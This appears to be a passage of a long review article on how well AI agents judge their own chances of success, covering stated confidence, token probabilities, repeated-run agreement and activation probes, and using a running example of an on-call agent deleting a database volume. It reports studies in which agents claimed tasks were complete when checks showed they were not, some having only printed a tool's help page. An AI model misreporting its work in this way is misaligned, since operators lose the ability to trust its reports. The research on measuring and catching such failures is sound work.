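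Before the work began, the second agent could read the problem and the code but not run anything. At three points during the work, it read the log so far. Afterwards, it received the problem and the finished patch. In a final variant, it was told to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate. The table gives the average estimate at each stage, with the AUROC in brackets.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
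|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway through | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
| After the work | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the work, looking for bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |

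Overconfidence was clearest in the estimates for finished patches. GPT-5.2-Codex gave the patches an average 73% chance of success, but 35% succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77% and 22% succeeded, while Claude Opus 4.5's was 61% and 27% succeeded. Most errors were overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 0.3.

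Discrimination was also poor. For all three models, the AUROC was higher before the work than after it, even though the agent had seen less. But with only 100 tasks, the 95% intervals are wide: 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after for GPT, and 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after for Claude. None of the individual differences is statistically significant, so the result is at most a hint that looking at a patch makes judgement worse. The intervals do support the conclusion that none of these estimates came close to separating good patches from bad ones.

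One task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, shows how a patch might mislead an agent. Before starting, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was that it didn't know the underlying browser engine's exact name for the setting. After seeing a plausible patch, it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

The agents' estimates fell as they worked, which Kaddour and colleagues call "cold feet". But the average estimates for successful and failed runs stayed within 0.05 of each other throughout. Claude's estimates fell slightly more on the tasks it solved (by 46 points) than on those it failed (by 38). An alarm that fired whenever confidence dropped would therefore have interrupted successful runs at least as often as failed ones. Gemini is a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, although its estimates remained 45 points too high.

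At the halfway point, Claude's estimates were little better than guessing at separating successes from failures (AUROC 0.52). Their average was 37%, only ten points above its true success rate, so someone who checked only the average might have called the model nearly calibrated. The average estimate fell to 17% three quarters of the way through, but was 61% for finished patches. The agent reviewing a finished patch presumably saw tidy code with few signs of the trouble it took to write.

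*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (June 2026) found overconfidence with three ways of prompting for confidence, and suggests that an agent tends to justify an action once it has committed to it. This can't fully explain the high estimates, because Kaddour and colleagues' estimates came from separate agents that had not committed to any action. Favouritism towards an agent's own work doesn't explain them either. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, but Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%, and all four estimates were too high.

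Asking several models for a second opinion wouldn't have helped much either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### Asking for bugs instead of approval

The bug-hunting prompt gave the best-calibrated estimates for the finished patches. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. An operator who accepted every patch rated 0.7 or higher would have let through 72% of the failures under the ordinary prompt and 45% under the bug-hunting prompt. Each review cost 52 cents with the bug-hunting prompt, compared with 23 cents with the ordinary one.

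An improvement like this can come from two different changes. If an agent subtracts 0.12 from every estimate, calibration improves when the estimates were too high, but the operator learns nothing about which patches are bad. If the agent lowers its estimates more for the bad patches, discrimination improves too. Kaddour and colleagues separated the two changes by comparing how far the estimates fell for patches that worked and patches that didn't.

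| | Fall on working patches | Fall on failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

The prompt only lowered GPT's estimates, for successful and failed patches alike. Recalibrating its ordinary estimates worked far better, with an ECE of 0.01, and needed no second prompt. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell further on the failed patches than on the successful ones, which suggests that the models found real bugs when they looked for them, but neither difference is statistically significant ($p = 0.18$ and $p = 0.09$).

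Searching for bugs clearly helped in at least one case. A patch to an online library catalogue added a missing identifier to the list of fields the program fetches, and an agent doing an ordinary review estimated an 85% chance that it would work. The agent looking for bugs followed the data one step further, noticed that a later function would drop the field before anyone saw it, and estimated 25%. The patch failed. In the shop, the equivalent would be to ask a second agent to list the ways deleting the volume could lose orders, which might lead it to check how recent the second copy is. With a model that responds as GPT did, though, this might only lower the estimate from 0.9 to 0.78.

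### Decisions where failure costs money

A model that overestimates its chance of success might still make sensible decisions if it discounts its estimates when deciding or learns from its mistakes. Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested this in the second of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (December 2025).

In the first experiment, which set a baseline, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families read 1,140 short Python tasks and estimated their chance of solving each one, after a warning that failure would be "very costly". The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before making its estimate. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve (an AUROC above 0.5). Overconfidence fell steadily from weaker to stronger Claude models, but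 not in the other two families.

In the second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine work contracts in a row. The model could decline a contract or accept it, earning one dollar if its code was correct and losing one dollar if it wasn't. The researchers chose the tasks so that half were within the model's ability. On average, a model that accepted everything would therefore break even, and one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract offered. After each accepted contract, the researchers told the model whether it had succeeded. They also told it in the instructions that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence.

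Only some models learned from this. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of those it was offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting at nearly the same rate and earned roughly nothing. All the models continued to predict success more than half of the time, even when they could see their record of failures.

Sonnet earned more even though its AUROC did not improve, so it had not become better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. But declining contracts at random would also have earned nothing, because half of the tasks were solvable. Sonnet must have been able to rank the tasks from the start, and it profited once it used that ability instead of accepting almost everything.

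Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the decisions followed from the estimates. For each level of accumulated profit, they looked for a threshold in the estimated chance of success above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These thresholds predicted nearly all of the decisions. The cost rule puts the threshold at 0.5 when gains and losses are equal. The models were risk-averse and used higher thresholds, which made up for some of their overconfidence. Their decisions were reasonable given their estimates, but they lost money because the estimates were inaccurate.

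This suggests that stated confidence is connected to what a model does. But the contracts were easier to judge than most real work, because the pool left out tasks of medium difficulty. It contained 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. The possible gain and loss were also equal, at one dollar each, whereas in the shop a wrong deletion costs a thousand times as much as a phone call.

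### Confidence over the course of a run

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of software problems, and allowed up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, the agent estimated its own chance of eventually succeeding. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the agents became familiar with each problem.

Only four of the ten models had a significantly higher AUROC after submitting their work than after the first step. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because their confidence grew quickly on the tasks they would go on to solve. It then fell below its starting value as their confidence slowly grew on the tasks they would fail. Models that reasoned before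 answering did no better than the others.

Claude Opus 4.5's confidence fell during the work in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, while the Sonnet models' confidence rose in Barkan and colleagues' experiment. The experiments differed in their models, their tasks and the question asked. Kaddour and colleagues had a second agent look through the log for signs of confusion, while Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work. Whether confidence rises or falls may therefore depend as much on who gives the estimate as on how the run is going.

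Lin and colleagues proposed the trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE) in their 2026 survey to measure this kind of drift. At several checkpoints during each run, the agent states its probability that the whole task will succeed. The TC-ECE is the ordinary ECE computed over all these probabilities together, each paired with the final outcome of its run.

Pooling checkpoints like this can hide large errors. Suppose an agent reports 0.6 at two checkpoints, step 1 and step 10. At step 1 there are 100 runs, of which 70 will succeed. By step 10, 50 of the successful runs have finished, and only 20 of the 50 still running will succeed. The agent's estimate is 10 percentage points too low at step 1 and 20 points too high at step 10. But 90 of the 150 pooled checkpoints, or 60%, belong to successful runs, so the TC-ECE is zero.

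Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap at each step $t$, which is the average confidence minus the success rate of the runs that reached that step. The gap grew towards the end of the run in all four set-ups. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require looking up several articles, and ALFWorld is the household simulation from the last section.

| Task and model | Early gap | Late gap | What ranked the runs better |
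|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | −0.10 | +0.29 | No clear difference |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.25 | +0.61 | Stated confidence |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | −0.12 | +0.42 | Step number |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | +0.30 | +0.83 | Step number |

The last column compares the agent's stated confidence with a simple predictor that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken. On ALFWorld, the simple predictor did much better, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.53 for Qwen's stated confidence, and 0.77 against 0.29 for Llama's. An AUROC of 0.29 is well below chance, which means Llama tended to be more confident in the runs that failed, so reversing its reports would have given an operator better predictions.

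The step number predicts the outcome because successful runs tend to finish early. In ALFWorld, an agent still working at step 45 of 50 is probably stuck. The agents could have inferred this from their own logs, but their confidence didn't fall nearly enough. Operators can easily check how long successful repairs usually take. If most are over within ten minutes, then forty minutes of work may be a better warning than the agent's own estimate of its chances.

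On HotpotQA, where runs took about three steps, the step number carried little information. Gemini's stated confidence ranked the runs better there but was much worse calibrated than the simple predictor. Gemini was the only frontier model in these tests, which Lin and colleagues ran in August 2026. Its late gap is based on only 13 checkpoints, and the long runs all come from two small open models in one simulated environment. I therefore put more weight on the method than on the specific numbers.

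ALFWorld includes a planner that gives the shortest way to finish each task, so Lin and colleagues could find the first step that took an agent further from its goal. This step came about a third of the way into the run for Qwen and a fifth for Llama. The agents' average confidence in the action they were taking at that step was 0.86 for Qwen and 0.84 for Llama. They later recovered the lost progress in about six runs out of ten, but they had usually used too many of their 50 steps doing so, and no more than one in ten of these runs succeeded.

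Confidence in a single action and confidence in the whole run are separate, as *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) also stresses. In ALFWorld, both agents were on average underconfident about their individual actions at every stage, but late in the run they were overconfident about the run as a whole. An operator who had checked the calibration of one kind of confidence would have learned little about the other.

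### Ranking without calibration

There is also evidence that stated confidence can be useful. *EET* (Guo, Xiao and colleagues, January 2026) used it to reduce the cost of running coding agents. The agent retrieves a summary of one similar problem it solved before, then gives its current patch a confidence score from 0 to 100. If the score is above 90, it stops and submits the patch. When choosing among several patches, it also stops producing more if the score is below 40. Over six combinations of agent and model, this cut costs by 32% on average, and the share of problems solved never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points.

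Guo and colleagues describe the scores as well calibrated, and give the share of patches that passed the tests at each level of confidence:

| Agent and model | Below 40 | 40–80 | 80–90 | Above 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless, GPT-5-mini | 8.7% | 24.8% | 36.5% | 63.6% |
| Agentless, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.1% | 22.9% | 46.5% | 78.2% |
| Trae Agent, GPT-5-mini | 13.8% | 28.7% | 47.0% | 88.7% |
| Trae Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11.9% | 33.2% | 52.1% | 92.6% |

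The pass rate rises with confidence in every row, so the scores rank patches, but they are not calibrated. If they were, patches scored between 80 and 90 would pass at least 80% of the time, whereas the highest pass rate in that column is 52.1%. Every pass rate in the 40–80 column is below 40%. Only five of the 16 pass rates fall inside the range their column requires, and four of those are in the lowest-confidence column.

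The same score also means different things for different agents. A patch scored above 90 has a 93% chance of passing if it comes from Trae Agent with DeepSeek and a 64% chance if it comes from Agentless with GPT-5-mini. Relabelling could correct this, but each combination of agent and model would need its own labels.

The ranking looks much better here than in Kaddour and colleagues' experiment. It's hard to say why, because these agents had a record of a similar success to compare with, and the problems were also easier and more varied. Guo and colleagues don't report how many patches fell into each group, so readers can't compute an AUROC to compare with 0.55 or 0.62. If the two outer groups were small, the scores would provide little information about most patches.

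Ranking was enough for Guo and colleagues' purpose, partly because they chose the threshold by experiment. On 100 tuning problems, the agent solved 12% with a stopping threshold of 80 and 24% with a threshold of 90, so someone who had trusted a score of 80 without testing it would have chosen badly. Stopping too early on a coding problem also leaves only that problem unsolved. Even in the best case in the table, 7% of the patches with the highest scores were wrong.

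### Claimed and verified completion

Most agents in ordinary use never state a probability. They report that the job is done, and an operator has to decide whether to believe them. *Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) compared such claims with what the agents had done.

Their 35 tasks, published in April 2026, are closer to infrastructure work than bug fixing is. The agent has to build an isolated environment, install a program analysis tool, compile someone else's project, and run the tool on it. The researchers built a working set-up for each task by hand and compared the agents' results with it. In each cell, the first figure is the share of tasks the agent claimed to have completed, and the second is the share that passed the manual check.

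| Agent | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAG-Agent | 73% / 9% | 98% / 6% | 49% / 3% | 93% / 23% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 100% / 9% | 100% / 20% | 100% / 57% | 87% / 63% |
| ExecutionAgent | 30% / 40% | 63% / 54% | 50% / 57% | 86% / 77% |
| AnalysisAgent | 77% / 54% | 97% / 75% | 94% / 91% | 97% / 94% |

With three of the four models, Mini-SWE-Agent claimed success on every task, so its claims gave no information about which tasks had succeeded. Some agents had only printed the tool's version number or help page. Others had run it on a toy example, or had compiled the project without analysing it.

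In two cells for ExecutionAgent, the verified rate is higher than the claimed rate. This may be partly because the claimed figures average three runs, while the verified figures come from one. But agents do sometimes fail to recognise their own successes. In one run, Mini-SWE-Agent produced a correct analysis of curl, then misread an old cleanup message as a sign that its environment had failed.

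AnalysisAgent, which the researchers designed themselves, has the smallest gaps between claimed and verified success on the stronger models. It works through fixed stages, receives shortened logs, and can't finish until a second call to the same model has examined the evidence. When the researchers removed this final check in a test with DeepSeek, claimed success fell from 97% to 77% and verified success from 89% to 69%, so the gap stayed at eight points. The check seems to have helped mostly by sending the agent back to finish its work. When they gave the agent full logs, the gap grew to 15 points. The researchers ran each version only once on 35 tasks, so a single task changes a success rate by about three points.

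The models in that study were fairly small, but larger models still have the problem. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models in November 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each agent worked through chains of 20 requests on the same software project. It submitted its work when it believed a request was complete, and it wasn't told whether the work passed hidden tests. Depending on the model, between 16% and 34% of submissions failed those tests.

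These silent failures mattered because later work built on them. Requests that started from a broken project failed about twice as often as those that started from a working one, and the agents eventually repaired only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed. On average, they finished 51% of the chains with everything working.

Writing and passing their own tests barely lowered the agents' chance of failure. Cuadron and Gupta also had five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, accept or reject finished work without knowing who had written it, and the models were right 53% of the time. Telling the agents only that verification had failed, then giving them one chance to repair the work, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. So the agents could fix some of their mistakes once external verification showed that they had made one.

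### Stated confidence in newer models

BOBA measures claims and verdicts, not probabilities. For probabilities from models released in 2026, the evidence is thinner and more mixed.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports a question-answering test from September in which agents had to find the evidence themselves and state their confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with an average confidence of 98.5%, and 83% of them were right. When the researchers buried the evidence among other material, it still gave 118 answers with confidence above 90%, and 81% of those were right. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the first condition and mildly overconfident in the second.

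*Blind Spots* (October 2026) has models estimate their chances of success on command-line tasks before they take any action. The large open model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set. Two models with 9 billion parameters were more overconfident, Tmax-9B by 22 and 24 points and Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. All three models lowered their estimates on the harder set, but by less than their success rates fell.

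Agents can be pessimistic about their own speed. In October, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 predict how long tasks would take them, and most of the predictions were too long.

Overconfidence can't be larger than the failure rate, so the smaller gaps for GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 don't by themselves show that calibration has improved a great deal over the 34 to 55 points that Kaddour and colleagues found after the work. A model that succeeds 83% of the time can overestimate its success rate by at most 17 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so by nearly 16. GPT-5.2-Codex was 38 points too high on tasks where the maximum was 65. Newer models fail less often, which shrinks the gap even if they still give an estimate of 98% for every task. Checking whether their self-assessment has improved would require testing them on tasks they often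 fail and measuring AUROC as well as the average gap. Fable 5's result suggests that some of the improvement is real, though it comes from question answering rather than a repeat of Kaddour and colleagues' experiment.

### From code repositories to running systems

Most of this research uses coding tasks because their outcomes are easy to check. Hidden tests show within minutes whether the agent succeeded, and a researcher can run the same task a thousand times from the same starting point. Infrastructure incidents are seldom this easy to check or repeat. A service may recover tonight and fail again next week because nobody removed the cause, and missing orders may go unnoticed until the end of the month.

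Some of the findings should still apply to agents on call. Such an agent also works in a loop of running commands and reading logs, and has to judge its own work without an answer key. Much of what it does, such as installing programs, editing settings and reading error messages, is what the agents in Bouzenia and colleagues' tasks were doing when they declared success too early. In BOBA's chains, as in production systems, a mistake stays in place and the next piece of work builds on it.

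Results may be better on infrastructure, because a running system gives feedback that a coding agent often lacks. After a repair, for example, the agent can check whether the error rate has fallen. Cuadron and Gupta found that even one message of this kind helped.

But the feedback covers only part of what an operator needs to know. In nearly all of these experiments, the agent estimated whether its work would pass a test. For the shop, the equivalent test is whether requests succeed again, and they would succeed even if the database had refilled from a stale copy and a week of orders was gone. None of the experiments asked an agent how likely its action was to do harm.

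These experiments also provide little evidence about the very high confidence that irreversible actions require. Barkan and colleagues' contracts are the only test here that penalised failure, and a risk-neutral model needed a confidence of only 0.5 to accept one. The shop's threshold is 0.9 with a fresh snapshot and 0.999 without one. Of Guo and colleagues' four combinations, only Trae Agent with DeepSeek passed even 90% of the time when it was most confident.

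## Experiments that compute confidence from probabilities, repeated runs and activations

The confidence that agents state is usually too high, but researchers can also compute a confidence score from the probabilities with which the model chose its words, the differences between several attempts at one task, or the network's internal activations. In experiments from 2026, all of these helped somewhat to predict whether an agent would succeed. How much they helped depended heavily on the model and the task, and none came close to supporting the 0.999 confidence that the shop's deletion requires.

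### Token probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token before choosing one, so a program can look up how probable each chosen token was. If the action at one turn has $L$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_L$, two common scores are

$$\text{SP} = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j, \qquad \text{LNSP} = \Bigl(\prod_{j=1}^{L} p_j\Bigr)^{1/L}.$$

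Sequence probability (SP) penalises length. If every token has probability 0.98, a command of 20 tokens scores 0.67 and one of 100 tokens scores 0.13. Length-normalised sequence probability (LNSP) is 0.98 for both.

The program then has to combine the scores of different turns. Suppose the shop's agent scores 0.95 when it reads the logs, 0.97 when it reads the metrics and 0.60 when it deletes the claim on the volume. The program could use the average (0.84), the lowest score (0.60) or the first (0.95). Even the 0.60 is hard to interpret, because the model may have split its probability between two volumes or between two equally good ways of writing one command. The model might also copy a volume's name from the logs with a probability near 1, whether or not that volume is the right one to delete.

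*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, published by Bouchard and Chauhan in August 2026, tests whether such scores predict success. Five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to the larger MiniMax-M3, worked through four sets of tasks. Three came from τ²-bench, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records for an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. The fourth, from BFCL-v4, consists of conversations that require calls to software functions. For each task, Bouchard and Chauhan recorded a reference run, in which the model always chose its most probable token, and three more runs with some randomness. They measured how well each score predicted whether the reference run succeeded.

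Their main comparison tests 12 token-probability scores on 20 combinations of model and dataset, giving 240 AUROCs. Of these, 91 were below 0.5, and 21 had a 95% interval entirely below 0.5. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecoms tasks, SP had an AUROC of 0.73 when averaged over the turns and 0.23 when taken from the first turn. For GPT-4o-mini, the lowest LNSP of any turn had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecoms tasks. An operator who chose that score for its retail result and then used it to escalate the least confident telecoms cases would have done worse than escalating at random.

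*From Sequence to Structure* (2026) found a similar reversal on τ²-bench. Sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.21 on airline tasks and 0.30 on retail tasks, compared with 0.49 and 0.52 for stated confidence. This may be because a stuck agent tends to repeat earlier commands, and a model assigns very high probability to text it copies.

### From repeated answers to repeated runs

Token probabilities mix up doubt about wording with doubt about substance. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar addressed this for single answers in 2023 with semantic entropy. One asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the groups $C$:

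$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{C} p(C)\,\log_2 p(C).$$

The original version computes $p(C)$ from token probabilities, but one can also count answers. Suppose the shop's agent explains the fault ten times in ten different wordings, giving the cause as a corrupt volume seven times and a full disk three times. The entropy is 3.32 bits if each wording is treated as a separate answer, and 0.88 bits if the answers are grouped by meaning.

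Comparing an agent's final answers isn't enough, because two runs could both end with "the database is healthy again" when one restarted a program and the other deleted a volume. Bouchard and Chauhan found that comparing final messages was, on average, the weakest way to measure agreement, so scores that compare what the agents did are more useful.

Action-set consistency compares the kinds of action in each run. Call the reference run $F_0$ and the $m$ reruns $F_1, \dots, F_m$, and let $S_j$ be the set of kinds in run $F_j$. The score is the average overlap between the reference run and each rerun:

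$$\text{ASC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{|S_0 \cap S_j|}{|S_0 \cup S_j|}.$$

The trajectory equivalence rate uses a second language model as a judge. The judge reads two full transcripts and decides whether they reach the same outcome, written $F_0 \equiv F_j$, without deciding whether the outcome is right:

$$\text{TER} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\bigl[F_0 \equiv F_j\bigr].$$

Suppose the reference run reads the logs, reads the metrics, and deletes the claim of the crashing copy. Three reruns on identical replicas of the shop go as follows:

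| Rerun | What the agent does | Overlap of action kinds | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads logs, reads metrics, deletes the claim of the *running* copy | 3/3 = 1 | No |
| 2 | Reads logs, reads metrics, queries the newest order, messages the engineer | 2/5 = 0.40 | No |
| 3 | Reads logs, reads metrics, queries the newest order, deletes the claim of the crashing copy | 3/4 = 0.75 | Yes |

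Action-set consistency is 0.72 and the equivalence rate is 0.33. The first rerun accounts for the largest difference between the two scores, because action-set consistency ignores which volume the agent deletes. The equivalence rate reflects that choice but depends on the judge. Bouchard and Chauhan checked their judge against the final state of the database for 1,365 pairs of runs. Of the pairs it labelled equivalent, 88% were equivalent, and it identified 93% of all the equivalent pairs.

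Agreement had its best results on the airline tasks. The table shows the AUROC of the best score of each type for each model. Self-assessment means showing the model the transcript and asking whether the run succeeded. The last column uses only the number of turns, on the assumption that shorter runs succeed more often.

| Model | Token probabilities | Self-assessment | Agreement between runs | Number of turns |
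|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Agreement between runs beat self-assessment for all five models, but with only 50 tasks the difference is statistically clear for just one, Qwen3.5-9B. For three of the models, counting turns did better than agreement and needed no reruns. Operators should try this baseline, like Lin and colleagues' step counts, before anything more elaborate.

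Agreement also did well on BFCL-v4, with AUROCs of about 0.71 to 0.77 for four of the models, but one form of self-assessment reached 0.75 to 0.85 there. On telecoms tasks, GPT-4o-mini's equivalence rate fell to 0.34. The model succeeded on only 11% of those tasks, so the judge was mostly comparing failures with other failures.

Over all 20 combinations, the best action-based agreement score had an average AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.69 for the best self-assessment score and 0.63 for the best token-probability score. Choosing the best score after seeing the results favours families with more scores. Action-based agreement had four and self-assessment had two, so the difference between them is negligible. Token probabilities came last despite having 12.

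Bouchard and Chauhan did not fit any of these scores to data, so the results on the four datasets show how well each score transfers between kinds of work. No family of scores was reliable on all four.

### Acting only when the runs agree

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, February 2026) used many more repetitions. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in total. The agents could search for documents, retrieve them, and submit an answer.

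When a model's ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, 82% to 87% of its answers were right, depending on the model. When the runs followed four or more, 41% to 65% were right. The best measure of disagreement for each model predicted wrong answers with an AUROC from 0.62 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 0.78 (Gemini 3 Pro). Mehta also asked three of the models for their confidence on 100 of the questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.55, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for agreement between runs.

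An agent can give the majority answer of three runs, or answer only when all three agree and pass the other questions to a person.

| Model | Right in a single run | Right by majority of three | Right when all three agree | Share of questions where all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
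| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting barely helped. Abstaining helped three of the models, but they declined to answer about 40% or more of the questions, and 12% to 13% of the answers they gave were still wrong. Part of the benefit comes from answers agreeing more often on easy questions. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy remained for three models but disappeared for Claude.

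Agreement between runs needs no fitting. Mehta fitted a model that combined it with stated confidence, but tested the model only on questions from the same set, where it did no better than agreement alone. A second test, on SWE-bench Verified, ranked the models by consistency in the same order but did not measure whether disagreement predicted failure. The evidence that disagreement predicts failure therefore comes only from question answering with three read-only tools.

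### Features of the whole run

Averages over a run discard the order in which things happened. An agent that starts uncertain and ends sure has the same average as one that does the reverse. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, published in January, keep more of this information by computing 48 features from the token probabilities of a whole run. The features describe how the probabilities change between steps, how much they vary within a step, what they were at the first and last steps, and how long the run was. A logistic regression turns the feature vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a confidence:

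$$c = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The model learns the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ from past runs with known outcomes. In the shop, it could learn that runs often fail when the last step has a low score, and it would then lower the confidence of a run whose deletion scored 0.60 after two high-scoring reads.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on eight benchmarks, with up to 500 tasks from each. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.70 for the average token probability of the last step. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was 0.71, compared with 0.61 for the same baseline.

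The most striking result was on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard questions. The expected calibration error was 0.66 for stated confidence and 0.03 for the fitted model, but the AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. Most of the improvement came from lowering confidence on tasks the agent mostly failed. Temperature scaling, the main recalibrated baseline, had little chance of matching this because it divides a score's log-odds by a constant, which can pull an overconfident score down towards 0.5 but never below it.

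Of these four studies, only the one by Zhang and colleagues fits a confidence model on one set of tasks and tests it on others. The figures in brackets are for a model fitted to the same benchmark it was tested on.

| Fitted on | Tested on | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 (0.082) | 0.73 (0.73) |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 (0.102) | 0.63 (0.71) |
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 (0.031) | 0.65 (0.64) |
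| Seven benchmarks together | GAIA | 0.118 (0.142) | 0.65 (0.69) |

The model transferred well between two sets of factual questions. When it was moved from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, to HLE, its ranking was just as good but its calibration was far worse. This is to be expected if the fitted constant $b$ reflects how often the agent succeeded on the earlier tasks. A model fitted to routine incidents at the shop could fail in the same way on a new kind of fault. It might still rank the riskier repairs correctly, but an operator who compared its confidence with a threshold of 0.9 would allow far too many of them.

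The result on GAIA, whose tasks require web searches, files and planning, is more encouraging. A confidence model fitted to seven other benchmarks was slightly better calibrated on GAIA than one fitted to GAIA itself. This is modest evidence for a general-purpose confidence model, because the test covered only 165 tasks and the AUROC was 0.65.

### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations contain information that never appears in the output. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a particular property from them. Researchers have used probes to separate known facts from unknown ones. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (September 2026), Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla trained probes to predict whether an agent's whole run would succeed.

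Their better probe takes the last layer's activations at the final token of each action, just before the action runs, and averages them over all the actions in the run except the final "submit". It then compresses the thousands of numbers in the average to 64, and a logistic regression turns those into a confidence. In the shop, the program would read the activations at the end of the deletion command, before Kubernetes receives it.

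Mammen and colleagues tested three small coding models on 200 Linux shell tasks, 1,014 database queries and 971 Python exercises, with at most ten turns each. They compared their probes with Zhang and colleagues' 48 features. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Model | Method | Linux shell | Database queries | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
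| | 48 features | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| | Activation probe | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Average token probability | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| | 48 features | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| | Activation probe | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The probe beat the 48 features in eight of the nine combinations of model and task type. The exception was DeepSeek in the Linux shell, where a second probe, which measures how the activations change between steps, scored highest, at 0.73.

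These results are promising because shell commands and database queries are close to what an on-call agent does. But Mammen and colleagues tested each probe only on held-out tasks of the same type it was fitted on. They don't report fitting a probe on database queries and testing it on shell commands, or testing one on a new kind of incident.

It's also unclear how well the method would work for models that reason at length before acting. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested probes that read a model's activations before it starts to answer. With gpt-oss-20b set to reason extensively, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 on one task and a more flexible probe had 0.76. The flexible probe did worse than the linear one on another measure, so using a more flexible probe may not always help.

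### Hard tasks and failing runs

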